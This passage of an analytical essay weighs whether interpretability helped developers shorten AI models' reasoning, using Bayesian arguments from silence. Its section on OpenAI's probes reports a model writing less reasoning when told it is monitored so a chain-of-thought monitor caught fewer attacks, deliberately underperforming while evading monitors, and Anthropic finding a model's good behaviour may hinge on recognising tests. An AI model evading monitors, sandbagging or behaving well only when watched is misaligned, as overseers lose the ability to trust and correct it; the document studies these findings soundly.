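| MMLU-Pro | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2 | 56.7% | 58.9% |

Moonshot suggests, based on an analysis it doesn't describe, that this training made the model better calibrated on questions that require extracting structured information, such as counting. The benchmark scores alone can't show whether K2.5 uses the same internal features to count objects in an image and items in a text, but examining its activations might have.

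### Explaining an architecture after building it

Researchers at DeepSeek and Qwen have used what they observed inside a network to explain new architectures. DeepSeek's example is Engram, a memory module that Cheng, Zeng and colleagues introduced in January 2026. Engram looks up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens, so the network doesn't have to use several layers to reconstruct a familiar name or phrase. *DeepSeek-V4* cites the Engram paper only as a direction for future models.

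Cheng and colleagues used the logit lens to investigate why this helps. They measured how far the prediction at each layer was from the final one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model finally gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the logit lens shows 0.5 and 0.5 at the fifth layer, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the final prediction is:

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

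If a model with the memory module already shows 0.8 and 0.2 at that layer, the divergence is only about 0.04. Cheng and colleagues found that the model with Engram got close to its final prediction in earlier layers than the one without it, which they interpret as leaving more of the network free for harder work.

The researchers did use interpretability here, but to explain a module they had already designed. Their analysis concerns how early in the network a prediction forms, rather than how many tokens the model writes. If Engram works like extra depth, it might let a model write fewer steps, for the same reason that looping might. To show that, DeepSeek would have to compare how many tokens otherwise identical models write with and without the module.

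Qwen's example is gated attention, which Qiu, Wang and colleagues described in 2025. They added a gate that can shrink an attention head's output towards zero after the head has combined information from earlier tokens. In their ordinary model, the first token received nearly half of the attention, a pattern called an attention sink. In the gated model, it received about 5%. The researchers had compared many positions for the gate by training models and measuring their performance. The disappearance of the attention sink then helped to explain why the best version worked and why it coped better with long inputs. Qwen later used gated attention in Qwen3-Next.

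DeepSeek and Qwen dealt with the same phenomenon differently. DeepSeek provides a place for surplus attention to go, while Qwen lets the network discard a head's output. Both changes affect how a model processes text it has already read or written, but a model with either change could still use extra tokens by checking its answer repeatedly.

Interpretability influenced the design of an older architecture, H3, from the start. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr", an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Mr" and makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. They argued that these heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

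Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues were trying to make state-space models match attention-based models at language. State-space models summarize earlier text in a memory of fixed size, so they need less computation on long texts. The researchers based a small test on the behaviour of induction heads, in which a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. Attention solved the test, but existing state-space models did badly. The failures suggested that these models lacked two abilities, remembering particular earlier tokens and comparing tokens across the text, and the researchers' own model, H3, includes a component for each.

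Fu and colleagues cited the work on induction heads and said how they had used it, which shows that efficiency researchers sometimes credit interpretability openly. They drew on an idea about what attention does and didn't need to read H3's activations to benefit from it, so a search for "probe" or "steering" alone would miss this kind of influence.

### OpenAI's probes and its interest in activations

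OpenAI used probes in Astra's biology and chemistry tests. A model that refuses dangerous requests may get a low score because it declined to answer, and not because it lacks the knowledge. OpenAI therefore uses probes to identify refusals and counts each one as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper estimate of what Astra could do. The card gives these results for three of the tests, along with the score at which OpenAI becomes concerned:

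| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

On the third test, the adjustment moves Astra from well below the threshold to above it, a difference equivalent to 16 of the test's 60 questions. The probes therefore affect how dangerous OpenAI judges the model to be. OpenAI doesn't explain what kind of probes they are, and they could be classifiers that read activations or ones that read only the response. Either way, OpenAI describes them as a way to measure a finished model, and they have nothing to do with response length.

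OpenAI is interested in activations partly because reasoning has become shorter. The monitors it tests in the system card are language models that read Astra's chain of thought, its actions or both. Astra's reasoning is less informative to these monitors than Sol's, and OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Some chains are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compares longer chains of similar length from the two models, the difference mostly disappears in several tests but remains in others.

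Astra can also write less reasoning when told that it is being monitored. In one test, OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy server. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, Astra wrote far fewer reasoning tokens and the monitor caught fewer attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Some successful attacks at the highest effort settings involved no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all of them.

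Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch, because a wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers and nearly 100% of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which saw the full record, caught almost none from either model.

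An activation monitor might do better here. If a probe can detect from Astra's activations whether an answer is right, as in the models Zhang and colleagues probed, it might also distinguish a question Astra can't answer from one it is deliberately getting wrong. Nobody has shown that such a probe would still work on a model trying to evade it.

OpenAI names activation monitoring as one of the alternatives it is investigating. Pachocki writes that training monitors with direct access to a network's internals could have great value, and that OpenAI is actively pursuing the idea. The essay's example is "confessions", a method in which a model gives a separate, honest account of what it did, but the system card lists confessions and activation monitoring as different methods. Access to internals may therefore include a model reporting on itself, as well as a probe that reads its activations.

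Training a monitor doesn't change the model it monitors. A developer could change the model by using the monitor's outputs as a reward in training, but neither the essay nor the system card describes OpenAI doing this with an activation-based monitor. The results of OpenAI's 2025 experiment with penalties from a chain-of-thought monitor also give it a reason for caution.

OpenAI reports that Astra's shorter reasoning gave the company more reason to study the model's activations, but doesn't say that studying them made the reasoning shorter.

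When OpenAI adjusts for length elsewhere in the card, it simply counts characters. HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, tends to reward long answers because they have more chances to include something the grader is looking for. OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2, so the adjustment is:

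68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 64.7

This length penalty has a published formula, but it applies to a test score. OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra's training reward included a similar formula.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole, and gives two examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was an alignment method that became essential to training early AI assistants, a clear case of spillover from safety research to capability. In the second example, capability research helped safety, because advances in reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. Neither example involves interpretability. Pachocki compares the study of a network's internals to neuroscience, which can explain small mechanisms but not yet the behaviour of the whole.

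### Google's probes and Anthropic's audits

Google DeepMind has gone from investigating activation monitors to using them. In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues described probes that read Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe takes far less compute than having a second language model read every conversation. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones, so the researchers designed new probes that worked better on long inputs. Their work informed the probes that Google then put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

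These probes monitor Gemini for misuse while it runs, and the researchers don't present them as a way to train it. "Long" refers to the text the probe checks, not to Gemini's reasoning. But the work shows that a developer can run probes on a large commercial model with an acceptable amount of extra compute. This is relevant to early stopping, which would also require running a probe during every response.

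Anthropic uses interpretability to audit models before release. In its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers looked for features that had changed during post-training and found that those related to fake or suspicious content had grown stronger. When they suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognizing that it was being tested.

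OpenAI approached the same problem by reading what Astra wrote. In a simulation of coding work inside the company, OpenAI found signs that Astra suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra had about 53% fewer serious violations than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded cases where either model voiced suspicion. Reading Astra's output can't rule out suspicion that Astra never wrote down. Anthropic's method of changing the activations and observing what happens can test for that. Its advantage should grow as models write less of their reasoning.

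Anthropic's audit used interpretability to examine what training had done to Sonnet 4.5, not to decide how to train it. In 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme came closer to using it for training decisions with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. By measuring how strongly training examples pointed in the flattery direction, the researchers could predict which data would make a model more prone to flattery. A developer could then remove those examples before training.

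The same procedure could in principle filter long-winded reasoning out of training data, using Azizi and colleagues' steering vector as the direction. To be worth using, it would have to work better than counting each example's tokens, which takes almost no compute. The persona-vector experiments focused on malice, flattery and invented facts, and used small open-weight models. They don't show that Anthropic filters Claude's training data this way.

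Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, comes closest to addressing wasted reasoning. During training, Anthropic noticed what it called "answer thrashing". The model would work out one answer to a mathematics or science question, start to give another, notice the mistake and go back over the problem, sometimes many times. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to examine the model's activations during these episodes and found that features related to panic and frustration were active.

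Anthropic used interpretability here to diagnose repetitive reasoning that appeared in training. It reported the finding in a discussion of the model's possible welfare, not as a way to save tokens. The finding would count as a contribution to token efficiency only if it had led to a change in training that made the loops rarer. Anthropic would also have to show that it couldn't have found the problem by searching the written reasoning for repeated changes of answer, which is how it first noticed the episodes.

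## What the absence of interpretability from these accounts can show

In its report on V4, DeepSeek doesn't credit interpretability with any saving in tokens, and neither do Moonshot, Anthropic and Meta when they explain their own savings. To conclude from this that interpretability played no part would be what historians call an argument from silence. The strength of such an argument depends on how likely the developer was to mention the method if it had used it.

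### When silence counts as evidence

In *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, Milstead describes the philosopher Timothy McGrew's test for cases where a historical author doesn't mention an event. The test uses three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event if it happened, that the author would have recorded it if they noticed it, and that the record, if made, would have survived and be known to historians. Multiplying them gives the approximate chance that we would have a record today if the event happened.

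The product of the three probabilities shrinks quickly as they fall. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. If all three probabilities are 0.9, an author's silence raises the probability that it didn't happen from 50% to 79%. If all three are 0.67, silence raises it to less than 60%.

For a developer's document, the disclosure rate is the product of three probabilities: that the writers knew about the method, that they chose to include it, and that the reader saw the passage. The writers may not know about the method even if their report is honest and complete. If one company uses interpretability to steer a model towards short solutions and another fine-tunes its own model on them, the second may benefit without knowing it. The third probability depends on how much of the report the reader searches, so if a mention is equally likely to be anywhere, searching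 only half the report halves the disclosure rate.

An argument from silence is even weaker when the account is second-hand. Milstead's main example is the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that the early bishop Papias didn't know the Gospels of Luke and John because the church historian Eusebius never says that Papias mentioned them. McGrew's three conditions must therefore hold for Papias and again for Eusebius. If each of the six has a probability of 0.95, the silence still raises a 50% belief that Papias didn't know these Gospels to 79%, but if each has a probability of 0.6, it barely raises it. Likewise, two press accounts of Kaplan's article on Anthropic's progress name no technique, but this is weak evidence because Kaplan would have had to name one and the reporters would have had to repeat it.

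Silence can also be strong evidence. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) explains why archaeologists rely on missing evidence more than most scientists do. People who live somewhere for a generation leave many durable objects, so if a careful excavation finds none from a given period, the site was probably uninhabited then. Wallach adapts a model that the philosopher Sober applied to missing fossils. If a search has an 80% chance of detecting a trace that exists, finding nothing is about five times as likely at an uninhabited site as at an inhabited one. If the chance is 10%, as it might be for a rare fossil, finding nothing is only about 1.1 times as likely.

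### Putting numbers on a developer's silence

Let p be the probability, before reading a document, that the developer used interpretability to shorten its model's reasoning. Let d be the disclosure rate. If the document doesn't mention interpretability, Bayes' theorem gives:

probability of use, given silence = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The top of the fraction covers developers that used interpretability and didn't say so. The bottom adds those that had nothing to mention.

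In a hypothetical group of 100 developers with p at 0.2, 20 used interpretability and 80 didn't. If they all publish detailed technical reports with a disclosure rate of 0.8, 16 of the 20 mention it. Of the 84 developers that don't mention it, 4 used it, or about 5%. If they all publish only a launch post with a disclosure rate of 0.05, 1 of the 20 mentions it. Of the 99 that don't, 19 used it, or about 19%.

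The table gives the results for other starting points. All the values are illustrative.

| Probability of use before reading | After silence in a launch post (d = 0.05) | After silence in a system card (d = 0.3) | After silence in a detailed report (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 19% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 49% | 41% | 17% |

When a launch post doesn't mention interpretability, readers have almost no reason to change their estimate of the chance that it played a part, so two readers who disagreed beforehand will still disagree. The same omission from a detailed report should lower their estimates a lot, though someone who began at 50% still has reason to be unsure.

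The starting probability that a developer used interpretability to reduce token use should differ between companies. Anthropic has a large interpretability team, and Google already runs probes on Gemini, so either could try such a method more easily than a company without that experience. But length penalties take few resources to apply and are well documented, so any developer has less reason to try something else.

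Wallach discusses the objection that an inference from absence is less objective the more it depends on assumptions that scientists may assess differently. That objection applies here because nobody has measured the disclosure rates. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer points out that scientists who study the ancient Earth appeal to missing evidence even where they wouldn't expect to find any, and argues that this is justified because it helps them investigate related assumptions. Silence could be used the same way here, to investigate assumptions about the disclosure rates.

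DeepSeek's past releases allow a rough check of how often it discloses its methods for shortening outputs. Its technical reports on V3.2, V4 and V4.1-Flash all name a length penalty. For V3.1 and the October update to V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek said that outputs had become shorter but didn't describe a method that outsiders could identify. This suggests a high disclosure rate for its technical reports and a low one for its other announcements. But the check may overstate how much the reports disclose, because a report that names one method affecting length counts as disclosure even if DeepSeek used a second method and left it out.

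### Why several silent developers add little

Even if one company's silence is weak evidence, silence from five strengthens the argument when it would be a strange coincidence for all five to leave interpretability out. *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* (2012), a blog post about a dispute over the empty tomb of Jesus, discusses this kind of reasoning.

AI developers might all stay silent about a tool they use for a shared reason rather than by coincidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that interpretability has become a standard tool for shortening reasoning, used by all five companies, and that each has a disclosure rate of 0.3. If they decide independently what to publish, the chance that all five stay silent about a tool they use is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Their silence would then lower the probability that interpretability is a standard tool from 20% to 4%. But if all five follow the same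 rule about what to keep secret, they either all disclose the tool or all stay silent. The chance of silence is then 70%, and the probability that interpretability is a standard tool falls only to 15%, the same as if there were one company.

The truth is probably between the two. The companies compete for the same customers, so they have similar reasons for secrecy. They also read each other's reports and copy what works. Qwen described on-policy distillation for its small models in 2025, and DeepSeek and Moonshot later used it to combine their specialist models. When companies share a training recipe, they all leave out whatever methods it leaves out, so even if several companies really didn't use interpretability, that may be the result of one decision.

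The calculation also concerns the industry as a whole, and other companies' silence is even less useful for a claim about a single company. Wallach similarly points out that finding nothing at one excavation site doesn't establish that there is nothing in the wider region. For years, the absence of human traces older than about 13,500 years at many American sites supported the view that nobody had arrived earlier, until discoveries at other sites strongly challenged it. DeepSeek's detailed report on V4 is likewise good evidence about V4, but it provides little evidence about what Anthropic did with Claude.

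### Other reasons for saying nothing

A developer may leave out a method because it is valuable. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment are direct evidence of this, because they removed information that could help other developers. Such secrecy hides the most effective methods first, so it is the main reason not to take the silence of a company that sells access to a closed model as evidence that it didn't use a method.

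Failed attempts tend to go unreported for the opposite reason. A team might spend a month steering a large model towards shorter reasoning, find that a length penalty works better, and never write it up. A company writes a technical report to explain the model it released, so it has little reason to list everything that didn't go into that model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports some drawbacks of its methods, but readers can't assume that every developer does the same.

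Some methods may seem too minor to mention. An engineer might spend an afternoon using a probe to find out why a model keeps checking its answers, then fix the problem by changing the training data. The report might describe the new data but would not mention the probe.

Fear of distillation is a less convincing explanation. Competitors could train on a model's chain of thought, which gives a company good reason to hide it, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. But they couldn't distill a model from a sentence saying that its developer used a probe. A company that fears imitation might still keep its methods as ordinary trade secrets.

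A source's motives also affect what its silence shows. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) model a source who wants people to believe something but also needs to be accurate. If such a source stays silent about a claim it would like to make, the claim is probably false. They tested this on 325 people, who read about a politician ignoring a question about whether tax reforms had worked. Participants took the silence as a bad sign for the reforms, especially when the politician was the finance minister, who would know the answer, or when the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal.

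The model fits OpenAI's reply to the reports of recurrent depth. If the company would have liked to deny that Astra uses recurrent depth, its failure to deny it suggests that it couldn't do so truthfully, which makes the reports more credible. The model fits the silence about interpretability less well, because a launch post isn't a reply to a question about interpretability, and it isn't clear what the developer would want people to believe. Anthropic might like to show that its interpretability research pays for itself, in which case silence would suggest that it had no such result to report. But it might equally want to avoid confirming that safety research makes models more capable, and then silence wouldn't suggest that it lacked such a result.

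### Whether the open reports show that black-box training is enough

People can draw at least three different conclusions from these accounts. Some think the detailed open reports show that interpretability isn't needed. Others think we can learn almost nothing from closed companies' silence. Still others think ideas from interpretability spread without being cited. Each view has a counterpart in a 2023 debate about publishing mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to work out in detail how a network computes its outputs. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether such findings could advance AI capabilities faster than safety. They recommended that researchers first share the findings most useful for capabilities with a small trusted circle, and publish the rest widely.

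The case for black-box training is strong. Moonshot and DeepSeek have published reward formulas that don't involve activations, and outside researchers have cut token use substantially with similar ones. The outside researchers ran their experiments to test training methods and described what they did, so this evidence doesn't depend on an argument from silence.

Hobbhahn and Chan made this argument more generally. They wrote that most advances in capability had come from a mixture of high-level insight and trial and error, and very few from interpretability. One commenter replied that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so publishing interpretability research helps safety relative to capabilities unless the research is unusually useful for capabilities. The commenter thought the record didn't show that it was.

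However, whether black-box training is enough depends on the saving in question. Moonshot's results with Toggle show that it can cut output by about a quarter, but not how Google made Gemini 3 Pro so much less wordy than Kimi K2.5. Google may have used a better base model, more training of the same kind, or something that no one has published.

Even if a published recipe is enough to reduce token use, it shows only one way to do so. A developer could have tried steering first, for example, because it is quicker to set up than a training run. The open reports are therefore good evidence that a developer can cut token use substantially without interpretability, but much weaker evidence that no developer used it.

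### What silence from closed companies is worth

Astra's reasoning became shorter, but OpenAI names no training method that shortened it. Its silence about interpretability is therefore weak evidence that interpretability played no part. OpenAI is equally silent about length penalties, distillation and a lower maximum length, and treating silence as strong evidence against all of these would rule out most of the possible causes of a change that did happen. The sensible conclusion is that OpenAI's documents very rarely name such methods, even when the company uses them. If its policy is never to name them, an initial 20% probability that interpretability played a part stays at 20%.

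Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post ran into the same difficulty with Anthropic. One guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights useful for capabilities. Another thought the team probably had almost complete freedom to choose its research, with any influence coming through hiring and company culture. The first then described the pressure more mildly, as a wish to do work that colleagues would find exciting. They argued from how organizations tend to behave, because they couldn't learn from the published papers what the team did for the rest of the company.

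Closed companies differ in how much they disclose, though. Meta disclosed its penalty on thinking time while Muse Spark was closed. Anthropic reported the features it found during Opus 4.6's answer thrashing, and researchers at Google DeepMind described the probes that monitor Gemini. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do, then, publicize interpretability when it concerns safety or the model's welfare. The chance that Anthropic would disclose using it in training may therefore be higher than a launch post would suggest, perhaps nearer the 0.3 in the table. But at that rate, Anthropic's silence would only lower a 20% probability of such use to 15%, and companies have more reason to hide a method that saves money than one that monitors for misuse.

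Silence is only weak evidence that a developer didn't use interpretability, but that doesn't make it evidence of secret use. The formula assumes that developers that didn't use interpretability always stay silent about it, so silence can never raise the probability of use above its starting value. The result changes slightly if some non-users would say openly that they hadn't used it. Suppose 10% of non-users would say so and 5% of users would disclose their use. Of the 100 imaginary developers, 19 users and 72 non-users would then be silent, and the probability would rise from 20% to 21%. Anyone who believes that a closed company is hiding an interpretability method needs other evidence, such as a leak, a patent or a former employee's account.

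### Ideas that spread without citations

The third view is the hardest to test. Researchers read widely, change jobs and talk to each other, so an engineer may act on an interpretability finding from years earlier without remembering where it came from.

Potts makes a broad case for this in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He credits the study of outlier values and attention sinks with fundamental improvements. He accepts that much of this work was informal and mixed with intuition and trial and error, but still counts it as interpretability. By that definition, DeepSeek's search for the extreme values that disrupted V4's training would count too.

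In the debate over publishing, commenters disagreed about how much engineers learn from interpretability research, and had no survey results to settle the question. One said that many machine-learning courses use the work of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, and predicted that leading practitioners would recommend Olah's pieces to anyone who wanted to become a better engineer. An opponent doubted that any of them would be among the ten most recommended works. The first commenter considered the top ten a high bar and would bet on it only at odds of two to one in their own favour. The opponent put the odds at about four to one against, arguing that engineers mostly need to learn about debugging and software libraries, and that Olah's work was popular in courses because it was interesting and well presented.

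There are also documented cases of interpretability research informing more efficient architectures. *Interpretability externalities case study* (2023) discusses H3, a state-space model whose designers drew on Anthropic's work on induction heads. It also discusses the later Hyena architecture, which built on H3 and cited the same work. The computation attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, n², while H3's grows with n × log n. Lengthening a text from 100,000 tokens to a million multiplies the first quantity by 100 and the second by only about 12. James Payor, a commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, thought that Anthropic's research was excellent but that publishing it had probably done harm, because it also inspired people trying to build better architectures.

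The case study drew a less worried reply, evidently from Chan, who wrote that other researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that none of those advances had reached state-of-the-art models as far as Chan knew. Chan concluded that because so few architectural ideas last, each failure provides little information, and a single success could still matter a great deal.

Steering vectors are closer to the subject of token efficiency. Another commenter on the case study named "activation additions", an early form of steering, as the only example they knew of interpretability leading to a new alignment method. Two years later, Azizi and colleagues used the same kind of intervention to shorten reasoning, as did SEAL. This looks like spillover from safety research, although the similarity doesn't prove where the later researchers got the idea. No developer has said that it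 uses steering for this purpose.

The third view is weak because it can explain any record. Young and colleagues recall Bertrand Russell's example of a teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. We would see nothing whether or not the teapot exists, so seeing nothing doesn't change how likely it is to exist. Likewise, if influence never leaves a citation, the lack of citations is evidence neither for nor against it.

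The view can be tested once it names a particular idea. One candidate is the idea that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" mark reasoning a model could do without. SEAL uses this idea to build its steering vector, but DLER picked out similar words without reading any activations. Anyone who reads a few long chains of thought would probably notice such words too. So a developer could train its model to re-check less without having got the idea from interpretability, even indirectly.

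### Using interpretability and gaining from it

A developer might use a probe without benefiting from it. Suppose a team uses one to find and remove training examples in which the model keeps reasoning after it has the right answer. If removing the longest examples would have shortened the model's reasoning by as much, the probe made no difference. A developer can also benefit from interpretability without using any of its tools, as Fu and colleagues did when they designed H3 around a finding about attention. Proof that a company used a probe would therefore not settle the more important question of whether interpretability helped.

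A company that publishes detailed reports is likely to mention a method that mattered, but may leave out one that failed or added little. A secretive company may leave out both. The table, whose figures are again invented, splits the earlier 20% probability into a 4% chance that interpretability made an important difference and a 16% chance that the developer used it with little or no effect. The probability that the open company's report would mention interpretability is 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. For the closed company's launch post, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05.

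| | Before reading | After silence in an open report | After silence in a launch post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used, with an important effect | 4% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Used, with little or no effect | 16% | 12% | 15% |
| Not used | 80% | 87% | 81% |

With these figures, if the open report doesn't mention interpretability, an important contribution from it becomes about a ninth as likely, while an unimportant use becomes only a quarter less likely. The lack of any mention in a detailed report can therefore be convincing evidence that interpretability didn't matter much to a model, even if someone on the team probably did look at the model's activations.

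How much a method contributes also depends on the alternatives. One commenter on the case study worried that any discovery about a network's internals would help capabilities more than safety, because capabilities are easier to improve. Another replied that a problem may be easy because there are already many ways to solve it, in which case one more adds little. Developers can already shorten reasoning with length penalties, token budgets, distillation or training on short solutions, so losing access to steering vectors would probably make little difference. Interpretability could matter more if it removed tokens that those methods leave behind, but the experiments on steering and probing haven't tested this.

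Interpretability may contribute partly by producing a result sooner than other methods would. If a probe reveals a fault in a length penalty in March, and token counts would have revealed it in May, the probe has contributed two months of savings, however large those savings are. The history of steering suggests that such gaps can be short. According to a commenter on the case study, another research group developed a method very similar to activation additions, called inference-time intervention, at about the same time. If either group had published nothing, the method would hardly have arrived later. Both groups were doing interpretability research, however, so the field as a whole may have made more difference than either paper did.

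A small contribution from interpretability to token efficiency so far is only mildly reassuring for researchers deciding whether to publish. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that a few findings account for most of the effects of research, so five harmless publications don't show that the sixth will be harmless. Lucius, one of the researchers they consulted, thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still very poor at explaining networks. If so, better tools should make it more useful for both safety and capabilities. A commenter who favoured publishing accepted this trade-off. They would rather have capabilities arrive six months sooner, with tools that let everyone easily inspect their models, than have the extra six months without those tools.
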